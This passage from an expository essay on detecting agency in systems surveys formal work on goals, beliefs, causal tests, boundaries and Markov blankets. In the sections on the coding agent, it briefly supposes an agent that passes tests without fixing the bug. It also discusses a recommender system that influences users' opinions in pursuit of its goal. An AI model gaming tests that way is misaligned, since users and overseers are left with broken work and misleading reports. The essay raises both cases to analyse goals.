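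The method gave a probability of 0.92 that a system moving at random for 100 steps was a device, but both the device and agent descriptions predicted its moves worse than guessing. On the error measure that Orseau and colleagues use, where lower is better, the device description scored 141.6 and the agent description 144.1. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step would have scored $100\ln 4$, or 138.6. The formula shows which description is better, but an observer must also check that the better one beats guessing.

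### Reading beliefs into a machine

An observer who can look inside a system can use its internal states as evidence, as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) shows when an observer can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. An *interpretation map* assigns to each state a set of probabilities about something outside the machine. When an input moves the machine into a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state must match the result of updating the old probabilities on the input by Bayes' rule.

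One of their examples is a machine that adds 1 to a count for one kind of input and subtracts 1 for the other. Call the inputs heads and tails. An observer can interpret the machine as trying to find out which of two biased coins produces the inputs, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that does so 25 per cent of the time. When the count is $k$, the machine's belief that it has the heads-biased coin is

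$$\psi(k)=\frac{3^k}{3^k+1}$$

Under this interpretation, the machine's belief that the coin is heads-biased is 0.5 when the count is 0, 0.75 when it is 1 and 0.9 when it is 2. Each additional head raises the count by 1, which triples the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin, as it should. If the counter got stuck at 10, the interpretation would fail, because the next head should change the belief but wouldn't change the count. The way the machine works therefore limits which beliefs anyone can consistently attribute to it.

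They don't settle the matter, though, because the same counter also fits a pair of coins with biases of 60 and 40 per cent if the observer replaces 3 with 1.5 in the formula. The inputs could even come from people walking in and out of a shop instead of a coin. Virgo and colleagues accept this because they want to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

Their condition can also be too strict. They show that if a machine has finitely many states, and every input has some chance, however small, of moving it from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretation is a trivial one in which the machine's beliefs never change. Cells and circuits are noisy, so a version of the condition for real systems would have to allow approximate reasoning.

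Interpreting a counter as having beliefs doesn't give it goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals by interpreting a machine as the solution to a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden. The machine's beliefs must still follow Bayes' rule, and its action in each state must be the best one for the goal, given the belief assigned to that state. Suppose the counter shows "H" when its count is above zero and "T" otherwise. An observer can interpret it as wanting to guess the coin's bias correctly, or as believing that its sensor reports every toss backwards and wanting to guess wrong. Both interpretations meet these requirements. Biehl and Virgo treat an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it, so a single machine can yield several agents.

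This approach also applies to thermostats. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Robots that perform tasks without any apparent model seemed to refute them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connected the claim to interpretation maps, for controllers that can observe everything about what they control. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the controller observe everything. An observer first chooses a range that counts as good, such as 19 to 25 degrees. If the thermostat can keep the room in that range indefinitely from some starting conditions, the observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about the room, meaning a list of possibilities that it narrows down or revises. The beliefs may be trivial,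 which is how they account for the robots. They say the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the thermostat, but they agree with Dennett that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

The most common objection to Dennett's test is that it is too easy to pass, since one can always invent a goal that fits. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) states a precise version of this as a theorem. For any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, there is some combination of a goal and beliefs that makes its behaviour the single best option. One can construct this combination by attributing to the system the belief that any departure from what it does would permanently ruin its chance of success. A rock, for example, can be described as believing that it will fail if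 it moves. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the theorem and questions whether anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

The theorem shows that a fitting goal always exists, but not that the goal is useful. Suppose that a robot makes 1,000 moves on the grid. With four options each time, a plain list of the moves takes 2,000 bits. The goal "make exactly these moves" is no shorter, because it includes the list. An observer also can't use it to predict the next move, because it lists only moves she has already seen. Naming one balloon out of four takes two bits, and with a map and a method for finding short routes, she may be able to use that goal to predict nearly all 1,000 moves and the next 1,000 as well. The shorter description and the successful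 prediction of new moves justify calling the robot an agent. The rock fails this test because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal and works just as well for prediction.

McGregor and colleagues largely agree. They doubt that invented goals of this kind will often help to explain a real agent, and they admit that they can't yet use their framework to tell which interpretations are better. They suspect the answer depends on the limits on what a system can compute or remember. The absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory, shows why such limits matter. A driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses both. Her best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An observer who didn't know about her memory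 would find the coin tosses hard to explain.

The appeal to simplicity rules out rocks, but it is less reliable in close cases because there are several reasonable ways to measure simplicity. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each rule by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by a program that is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. If the observer also penalises programs for running slowly, but doesn't count the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, Orseau and colleagues propose, for example, doubling the penalty for complicated goals. A choice like that could determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent, though it won't make a rock one.

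Even a good interpretation can get a system's beliefs wrong, because the system's goals affect which beliefs its actions seem to reveal. Suppose a woman books a taxi over a bad phone line and is 90 per cent sure the booking went through. If it did, nothing else she does matters, so she acts as though it failed and books again. Someone who judged only by her action might conclude that she thinks the first booking failed. McGregor and colleagues find the same effect mathematically in systems that need to succeed only once. An observer can always interpret such a system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided the updates assume it has not succeeded yet.

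### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that should pass any test based on behaviour and yet, he argued, has no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length in a table. When someone types a remark, the machine looks up a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. An observer would predict it best by treating it as a person who understands the questions and wants to answer them, even though all the thinking took place when the programmers wrote the table.

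Nobody could build this machine. There are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny fraction of the strings make sense, but the number of sensible conversations still grows exponentially with their length. A machine that handles long conversations well must therefore use a method that needs less storage than a lookup table. Any table that fits inside a real computer leaves out some conversations, and the stance will fail when one of them comes up.

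However, Block only needed such a machine to be conceivable, and it is. If agency requires a certain kind of inner process, good predictions can't guarantee it. Finding consistent beliefs inside the machine can't guarantee it either. A machine that stores its whole history has a separate state for every possible history, so an observer can assign to each state whatever belief Bayes' rule gives for that history. Block's table would therefore pass Biehl and Virgo's test if its answers were the best ones for some goal.

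Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose policy network can play at a high level without searching ahead. The network can be described mechanically, as a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or as an agent that wants to win at Go. They consider it a strong candidate for the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the position on the board. Taking that stance is reasonable for someone trying to beat the network, but someone who wanted to know whether it plans ahead would have to study how it computes its moves.

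### Seeing agents where there are none

People take the intentional stance far more often than it helps them predict what a system does. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all of them described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room.

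Reactions like these are evidence about people, not about triangles or programs. Treating a system as an agent is justified only if it predicts new behaviour better than a simpler description does. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. Someone who knows that it follows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is less tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls.

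The same check works on a chatbot that apologises for a mistake. If it regretted the mistake, one would expect it to be more careful next time. But if it keeps no memory between conversations, it is just as likely to make the mistake again in the next one. The description "it produces an apology when a user complains" predicts both the apology and the repeated mistake. The chatbot may still have goals, and it may still be useful to say that it is trying to answer the question.

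### How the five systems fare

A thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues note that the mechanical rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The mechanical rule is slightly better because the goal also predicts behavior that thermostats don't show. A system with that goal might be expected to do something about an open window.

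Treating *E. coli* as an agent works better for some predictions than for others. Assuming that it wants food, we can predict well where a population will gather. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients and that it can't use. To predict this, we must either add that the bacterium mistakes them for food or use the rule that it tumbles less when its receptors detect more of certain molecules. The rule is more accurate and hardly longer, so a biologist who knows it gains little from the intentional stance.

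Treating a honeybee swarm as an agent helps predict where it will settle. In an experiment published in 2001, Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones. The swarms chose the good box in four trials out of five. Assuming that a swarm wants the best available home predicts most of these choices, while predicting them mechanically would require tracking the dances of hundreds of scouts. The swarm therefore counts as an agent for anyone who wants to know where it will settle, but a researcher would still need to study the dances to explain the trial in which the swarm didn't choose the good box.

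The *coding agent* is an agent by this standard, and more clearly so than the bacterium. A programmer who knows that it is trying to fix the login bug can predict that it will open the login code, run the tests and try again if they fail, whereas no one can predict its next edit from its billions of numerical weights. It is harder to say which goal predicts its behaviour best, because "it wants the bug fixed" and "it wants the tests to pass" predict the same behaviour until the agent finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. How strongly its behaviour serves one of these goals has to be measured separately.

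The best description of the *person working with the coding agent* changes as the work goes on. While the two agree, treating them as a single agent that wants a working login page predicts what they will produce, and also that she will finish the job by hand if the software crashes. When she rejects the software's first attempt, an observer predicts better by treating them as two agents, because she wants the page to look a certain way and the software is working from an instruction that didn't mention this.

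## Can an intervention show that a system acts for a goal?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that to tell whether a system acts for a goal, an observer needs to know what the system would do if the world worked differently, as well as what results it produces. The paper uses the example of a rock that falls into a pipe and happens to fit it exactly. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, so an observer who looked only at results might conclude that it wants to keep the water out. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would be no bigger and the water would run past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

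Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. An experimenter can test for this by changing those effects. The test also works in cases too simple for the method of Orseau and colleagues, who compare how well a goal and a mechanical rule predict what a system does. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, there is almost no behaviour to predict, but an experimenter can still swap the consequences of the two options and see whether the choice changes.

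### A mouse on ice

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it was heading for 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

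$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

If it heads left, its chance is 0.30.

A causal model of this situation has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each affects the next. Kenton and colleagues give each one a *mechanism variable*, which represents how its value is determined. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Putting the cheese on the left in nine out of ten trials from now on changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn this and change its policy.

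An experimenter can then look for an agent in four steps.

1. She finds out which mechanisms respond to which, by holding everything else fixed and varying one at a time. When the cheese is usually on the left, heading left gives a 0.70 chance of success, and the mouse switches to the left. When she returns the cheese to the right but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side 75 per cent of the time, heading left is again the better choice, and the mouse again switches. Its policy therefore responds both to the cheese and to the ice.
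2. She separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. She breaks the link between position and cheese by feeding the mouse equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to suggest that the mouse wants it for the sake of something else.
3. She checks that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. She breaks the link between direction and position by carrying the mouse to a random side whichever way it heads. If it still turns towards wherever the cheese usually is, it may be following the smell by reflex.
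4. She labels the results. The direction is a decision, because the mouse's policy responds to the cheese only when its choice makes a difference. The cheese is the goal of that decision. Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must always choose the best available policy and break ties the same way each time, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. Real mice don't meet these conditions. A mouse that learned to turn left to get cheese might keep turning left in step 3 out of habit. So the theorem shows that the procedure works for ideal decision-makers, but not how often it will be wrong about animals or software.

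Requiring behaviour to change also rules out some of the trivial goals we could attribute to a rock. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything is an ideal agent if its utility function gives every outcome the same number. They therefore call something a "non-trivial" agent only if it behaves differently in at least two situations, which a rock doesn't.

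The procedure can also show which of its effects a system is aiming at. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it had no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the model comes from. Suppose engineers fit the model to past data on how people reacted to recommendations. If recommendations began to shift people's opinions in a different way, the new data would change the predicted clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. By the causal test, the system would be influencing opinions in pursuit of its goal, even though nobody had told it to.

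### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose that someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, so the thermostat switches the heater on. The room cools to 17 degrees, which is still below 20, so the thermostat leaves the heater on and the room keeps getting colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change.

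A less drastic intervention could make a fixed rule look like adaptation. If someone opens a window, the thermostat will run the heater for longer, but it is still following the rule "on below 20 degrees" in a colder room. Rewiring the heater is a better test because following that rule then defeats the goal.

The result is different if the test includes the people who designed the thermostat. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on above 20 degrees. The thermostat and its design process therefore pass the test together, provided the designers know about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues consider this insight important because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

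However, including the designers makes the test very easy to pass. A mason who cuts a stone to plug a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the mason and the stone pass together, even though the stone does not act for a goal. The engineers would also pass without the thermostat. The wider test establishes the thermostat's purpose, which helps to predict what next year's model will do with next year's heaters, but predicting what the thermostat on the wall will do tonight requires testing it without its designers. Biehl and Virgo leave out the creation process and look for a goal only in the finished machine.

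### Trained policies

A policy trained by reinforcement learning raises the same issue. Suppose engineers train a robot to drive to its charger, freeze its policy so it can't learn, and then swap the controls for left and right. The robot will steer away from the charger. If they train it again with the controls swapped, it will learn to reach the charger. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

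Including the training can also change which goal the test finds. If the charger was always in a red corner during training, the frozen policy may head for red corners wherever the charger is. But if the engineers had moved the charger before training, the robot would have learned to go somewhere else. So the training process pursues the charger, even though the policy it produced pursues red corners.

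Some frozen policies do adapt. If engineers trained the robot with many arrangements of its controls, it might learn to start each journey by trying a control to see what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, note that people can teach a language model some things through its prompt without changing the trained network. One could say that such a system changes its policy during the task, or that it follows one fixed policy that takes earlier observations into account. Which description applies depends on the variables an observer chooses, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices.

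### What an adaptable agent has to know

A robot needs to know very little to cope with one swapped pair of controls. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, in almost all the decision problems it considers, an agent that decides optimally after every change of a certain kind must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the model is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. For example, a doctor may move to a ward where all the patients have received a drug she hasn't seen in use. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the drug affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

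The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. The commuter who takes her umbrella whenever her chance of getting wet without it is above 20 per cent can illustrate this. Suppose somebody tells her, truthfully, that a sprinkler will soak her route with probability $m$, whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is $p$, she is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it when

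$$m+(1-m)p=0.2$$

If she starts taking the umbrella when $m$ reaches one ninth, $p$ must be 0.1. An observer who knows her utility function can therefore work out the chance of rain from her behaviour. With enough interventions on enough variables, Richens and Everitt can also recover which variables cause which.

Their assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, although it knows what has changed. Its decision also must not affect the environment that its utility depends on. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but the mouse and the thermostat don't. Richens and Everitt say this last assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect to be able to drop it.

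Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that do act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, such as the successive steps in repairing a machine. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ is an estimate calculated from the agent's choices, then

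$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that $P$ is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as an ideal one. If it can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate will be within 0.10 of $P$, and with 10,001 sub-goals it will be within 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model to handle long tasks.

Richens and colleagues find the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two sub-goals, only one of which it can achieve. For instance, a robot could choose between getting a door to open more than $k$ times in 100 pushes and getting it to open at most $k$ times. If its choice switches when $k$ is about 70, its policy contains the information that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

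The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them and reach any of them from any other, and that the probabilities don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents whose goals combine only two sub-goals. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still had a low average error. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy can contain no information about the probabilities.

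These theorems don't show how the agent stores its model or whether it uses the model to plan. They hold whatever the agent's internal design, so a lookup table like Ned Block's would also contain a world model if its entries led to good enough choices. They also don't show that everything with a world model is an agent, since a weather simulation can predict storms without trying to achieve anything. Nor do they establish that today's language models have accurate world models, because nobody has shown that they meet the required standard across all the goals or changes that the theorems cover. A coding agent's high score on a set of programming tasks is much weaker evidence than meeting that standard would be.

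### When nobody can run the experiment

Experimenters can't carry out many of the interventions the causal test requires. To test a central bank, economists would have to change how interest rates affect prices throughout a country, tell the bank about the change, and hold everything else fixed. Kenton and colleagues also offer their procedure as a guide for thought experiments, but the answer then depends on what the person doing the thought experiment already believes about the bank.

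Software is easier to test because an experimenter can copy it and start again. But the number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Testing 20 on-off variables can require nearly 100 million comparisons, because there are 380 ordered pairs to check, each under as many as $2^{18}$ settings of the other variables. Kenton suggests merging variables when there are too many. He expects that this won't usually affect whether the procedure finds any agents at all, but he has no results to confirm it.

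A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret, because the system may have no goal or may not have noticed the change. A mouse that needs 200 trials to learn where the cheese has gone will look like a fixed device to someone who watches only 20. MacDermott and colleagues propose intervening over different timescales and measuring how fast and how well a system adapts, which would make agency a matter of degree.

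The longest of these timescales is evolutionary, with a lineage adapting over many generations. Suppose a researcher grows *E. coli* in dishes where sugar always comes with a slow poison that the cells can't detect. A single cell won't adapt, and will keep swimming towards the sugar until it dies. But if some mutants ignore the sugar and survive on other food, their descendants will take over. The lineage will then have adapted, as the designers do in the thermostat example.

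The causal test therefore puts a single bacterium in the same class as a thermostat, at least for this intervention, whereas they are opposites in the biological account. MacDermott and colleagues do count bacteria as agents, but they count adaptation by evolution. Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to observe this adaptation in a laboratory. For elephants, a biologist would have to argue from fossils and related species that their ancestors would have evolved differently in a different environment.

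### Testing the five systems

| System | Change in what its actions do | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes, if the designers know |
| Bacterium | Swimming towards sugar leads to poison | No | Yes, over generations |
| Honeybee colony | A rich and a poor feeder swap places | Yes | Yes |
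| Coding agent | A tool stops saving its edits | Often | Yes, with retraining |
| Person with coding agent | Most customers now log in by phone | Yes | Yes |

The *honeybee colony* passes the test when it forages. In an experiment published in 1991, Thomas Seeley, Scott Camazine and James Sneyd offered a colony two feeders with sugar solutions of different strengths, then swapped the solutions. Within hours, most of the foragers had moved to the feeder that now held the stronger solution. The colony would probably fail a similar test of how it chooses a home. If the cavities that swarms prefer became deadly in winter, a swarm would find out only after moving in, so any change in preference would have to come from evolution.

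A *coding agent* that reads a file back and finds its edit missing can try another tool, even though its trained network stays the same. The causal test can also help show whether the agent's goal is to fix the login bug or only to pass the tests. An engineer could truthfully tell the agent that the tests will now pass whatever it does. If the agent still adjusts its edits to whatever would make the login work, a working login isn't just a means of passing the tests. The working login could still be a means to something the engineer left out of her causal model, such as the user's approval.

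The *person and her coding agent* pass together, because if she learns that most customers log in by phone, she will change her instructions and the software will write different code. But this doesn't show whether they are one agent or two. Kenton and colleagues considered a person and a robot that share a goal, where only the person knows exactly what it is. Their procedure assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake, since the case breaks one of their assumptions, and they leave telling such partners apart to later work.

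## Where does an agent end, and does the observer decide?

Anyone running the causal test first has to decide what to include in the system. A thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when its designers are included, and both results are correct. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame*. The term comes from physics, where a passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

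Abel and colleagues take three conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues (a boundary, a source of action and a goal) and treat adaptation as a fourth. They argue that an observer can't check any of the four without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

### Four choices

To illustrate the *boundary*, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. If a man in a dark room holds a stick loosely, he feels the stick, so it is one of the objects around him. If he grips it firmly and explores the floor with it, he feels the floor at the far end, and the stick works as part of his arm. An observer could reasonably put the stick on either side of the boundary.

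The *source of an action* depends on the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird, which is the source of its wingbeats, with a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But if a causal model of the building site contains only the wall and a car parked beneath it, the damage to the car starts with the wall. The crane operator becomes the source only when somebody adds her to the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure likewise finds agents only relative to the variables in the model.

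An observer needs some principle for ruling out the trivial goals that fit any behaviour before saying that a system has a goal. A preference for simple goals helps, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that it can't separate what an imperfect agent wants from the mistakes it makes. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a skilled one who wants to lose.

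Whether a system *adapts* depends on which changes count. Suppose a robot stops at red lights and goes at green ones. Its behaviour changes with what it sees, but it always follows the same rule. Abel and co-authors proved in 2023 that any policy can count as either adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one treats as meaningful.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. They also conclude that *any* measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which is more than their evidence supports. They claim only that two plausible frames disagree in some cases about the source of an action, and in many cases about adaptation. All plausible frames might still agree about some systems, probably including a woman buying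 bread.

### The robot that couldn't see the coin

Reinforcement learning provides the most precise support for the claim about boundaries. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that plays video games, with a step that shrinks the picture on the screen before the program chooses a move. An engineer can count this step as part of the agent or the environment. The choice doesn't change how the program plays, but it can change the best possible policy.

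A simplified version of one of Jiang's examples shows how. A robot chooses between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. It tosses the coin it chose and wins a point if it calls the result correctly. Its camera films the coin after it lands, but software then blurs the picture so that heads and tails look alike.

If the blurring belongs to the environment, the robot receives only the blurred picture. Its best policy is to choose the biased coin and call heads, which wins 0.9 points on average. If the blurring belongs to the robot, the robot receives the sharp picture. Its best policy is then to call whatever the picture shows, which wins every time with either coin. The choice of coin therefore matters only with the first boundary. Jiang shows that this can ruin a common way of training machines. A blurred robot trained to imitate a sharp-sighted one would learn nothing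 about which coin to choose.

But some quantities don't depend on the boundary. A robot that always chooses the biased coin and calls heads will win 90 per cent of its tosses wherever an engineer draws the boundary. Jiang points out that this holds for the expected score of any fixed policy, because one can measure it by running the system and counting. The boundary does affect how well the robot could have done, and therefore how good 90 per cent is.

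### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues say several times that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but having a choice doesn't make it arbitrary. The passenger's speed is relative, but two observers who agree to measure it from the track will get the same answer, and either can work out what someone on the train would measure. Some facts, such as whether two trains collided, are the same in every frame.

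The observer also has more freedom in some of the four choices than in others. Two people who draw different boundaries are usually talking about different systems, so they don't contradict each other. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and also base their argument on the other three conditions. The dispute about adaptation is mostly about what the word means, since both sides agree on what the robot does at every light. The choice of variables is more constrained, because a causal model that leaves out the crane operator will wrongly predict that sending her home makes no difference to the wall. An observer who attributes a goal to a system can test that attribution on behaviour she hasn't seen yet.

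The boundary then depends on the observer's purpose. An employer who wants to know when a programmer will finish a feature should count the coding agent as part of the system, while an examiner who wants to know what the programmer has learned should leave it out. Neither choice is arbitrary, although nothing about the programmer or the software favours one over the other.

Later formal work builds the observer's choices into the definitions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), an observer lists the signals that can pass between two systems and says which are actions and which are observations. An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of signals, and an environment is any rule that does the same for observations. These definitions are symmetrical, so swapping the two lists turns every agent into an environment and every environment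 into an agent. A room then counts as an agent whose actions are temperatures and whose observations come from the heater. The symmetry is convenient for proving theorems, but it leaves open what distinguishes the thermostat from the room.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) adds conditions that could distinguish them. The observer chooses what counts as outside the system, how coarsely to describe it, and how far ahead to look. Given those choices, the system is an agent if it can keep itself within a safe range, its description stays stable over time, and its available actions can make a difference outside it within the chosen period. The paper compares systems only under the same choices, and argues that agency is therefore not an arbitrary effect of observation. For example, comparing the difference a bacterium can make in a minute with the difference a thermostat can make in a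 day would reveal little.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) shows how widely proposed boundaries can differ. It treats an agent's body and environment as a single physical system, and places the boundary between that system and a higher level of organisation within the agent. On this view, Bohr's arm is on the same side of the boundary as the stick.

### Markov blankets

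Some researchers hope to find the boundary in a system's own behaviour, so that the observer doesn't have to choose it. The best-known attempt uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were trying to predict what it senses. "Free energy" measures how poor those predictions are. Friston and his colleagues mark the boundary of such a system with a *Markov blanket*, a concept Judea Pearl introduced into the study of probabilistic models in the 1980s.

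Let $\psi$ be the states outside the system and $\lambda$ the states inside it. Between them are sensory states $s$, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states $a$, through which the inside affects the outside. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if

$$p(\psi,\lambda\mid s,a)=p(\psi\mid s,a)\,p(\lambda\mid s,a)$$

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. For a bacterium, $s$ might be the state of its receptors and $a$ the rotation of its flagella. A biologist who knew both would learn nothing more about the cell's internal chemistry by measuring the sugar in the water.

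The formula applies to many things that aren't agents. In a long row of dominoes with uneven gaps, a falling domino sometimes misses the next. Once we know whether the tenth domino fell, knowing which of the first nine fell doesn't help us predict the rest. The tenth domino is therefore a blanket, but the dominoes beyond it aren't an organism.

Blankets also depend on the model. If a commuter decides whether to take an umbrella only from the forecast, the forecast separates her decision from the weather. If she also looks out of the window, it no longer does, and a modeller who left out the window would put the blanket in the wrong place. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* that work on the free energy principle confuses *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a scientist's model, like contour lines on a map, with *Friston blankets*, which are supposed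 to be physical boundaries in the world. They say supporters of the principle can keep to the statistical concept, which doesn't tell them where minds or organisms end, or add assumptions about what is real, in which case the boundary depends mostly on those assumptions and little on the mathematics.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found problems in the mathematics. Friston originally defined the blanket by direct influence, so that the inside and the outside may affect each other only through the blanket. Later versions used the conditional-independence formula above. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. For example, if two people communicate only by writing on a whiteboard, the whiteboard meets the original definition. But after someone wipes it clean, both people still remember yesterday's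 message. The whiteboard in its present state doesn't meet the formula, because anyone who learns what one person remembers can still guess what the other remembers.

Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to a central step of the original argument, the claim that the motion of a system's internal states can always be rewritten as a reduction of free energy. They conclude that a blanket isn't enough to justify interpreting those states as beliefs about the outside world. They also show that an assumption in some later versions, combined with the original definition, prevents the "sensory" states from directly affecting the internal states. They don't claim to have refuted the general idea, and their criticisms don't apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

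*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply from the principle's defenders, suggests reading the critique as aimed at early formulations of the principle. It also describes a thing as defined "stipulatively" by its Markov blanket. Stipulating a boundary is a reasonable way to begin a theory, but an observer who does so has chosen a frame and can't then cite the blanket as a discovery about where the system ends. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) places readings of the blanket on a continuum, from a useful modelling device to a real boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes the boundary from the way an organism's processes maintain one another, as the biological account does, and uses blankets only to redescribe that boundary in terms of probabilities.

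### Systems that predict their own future

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) imagines visitors to another planet who must identify the individuals there without knowing what life looks like. It proposes that the visitors measure everything they can over time and look for groups of measurements whose earlier values predict their later ones.

Their measures use *mutual information*. $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the same quantity for someone who already knows $Z$. If $S_n$ is the state of the system at time $n$ and $E_n$ is the state of its environment, the three main measures are

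$$A^*=I(S_{n+1};S_n),\qquad A=I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n),\qquad nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

$A^*$ measures how well the system's present predicts its future. $A$ measures how much the system's present adds to that prediction when the environment is already known, and $nC$ measures how much the environment adds when the system is already known.

Three devices with two states each show how the measures differ. All of them update once a minute.

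- A *loose switch* has a 90 per cent chance of staying as it is and a 10 per cent chance of flipping, whatever happens around it.
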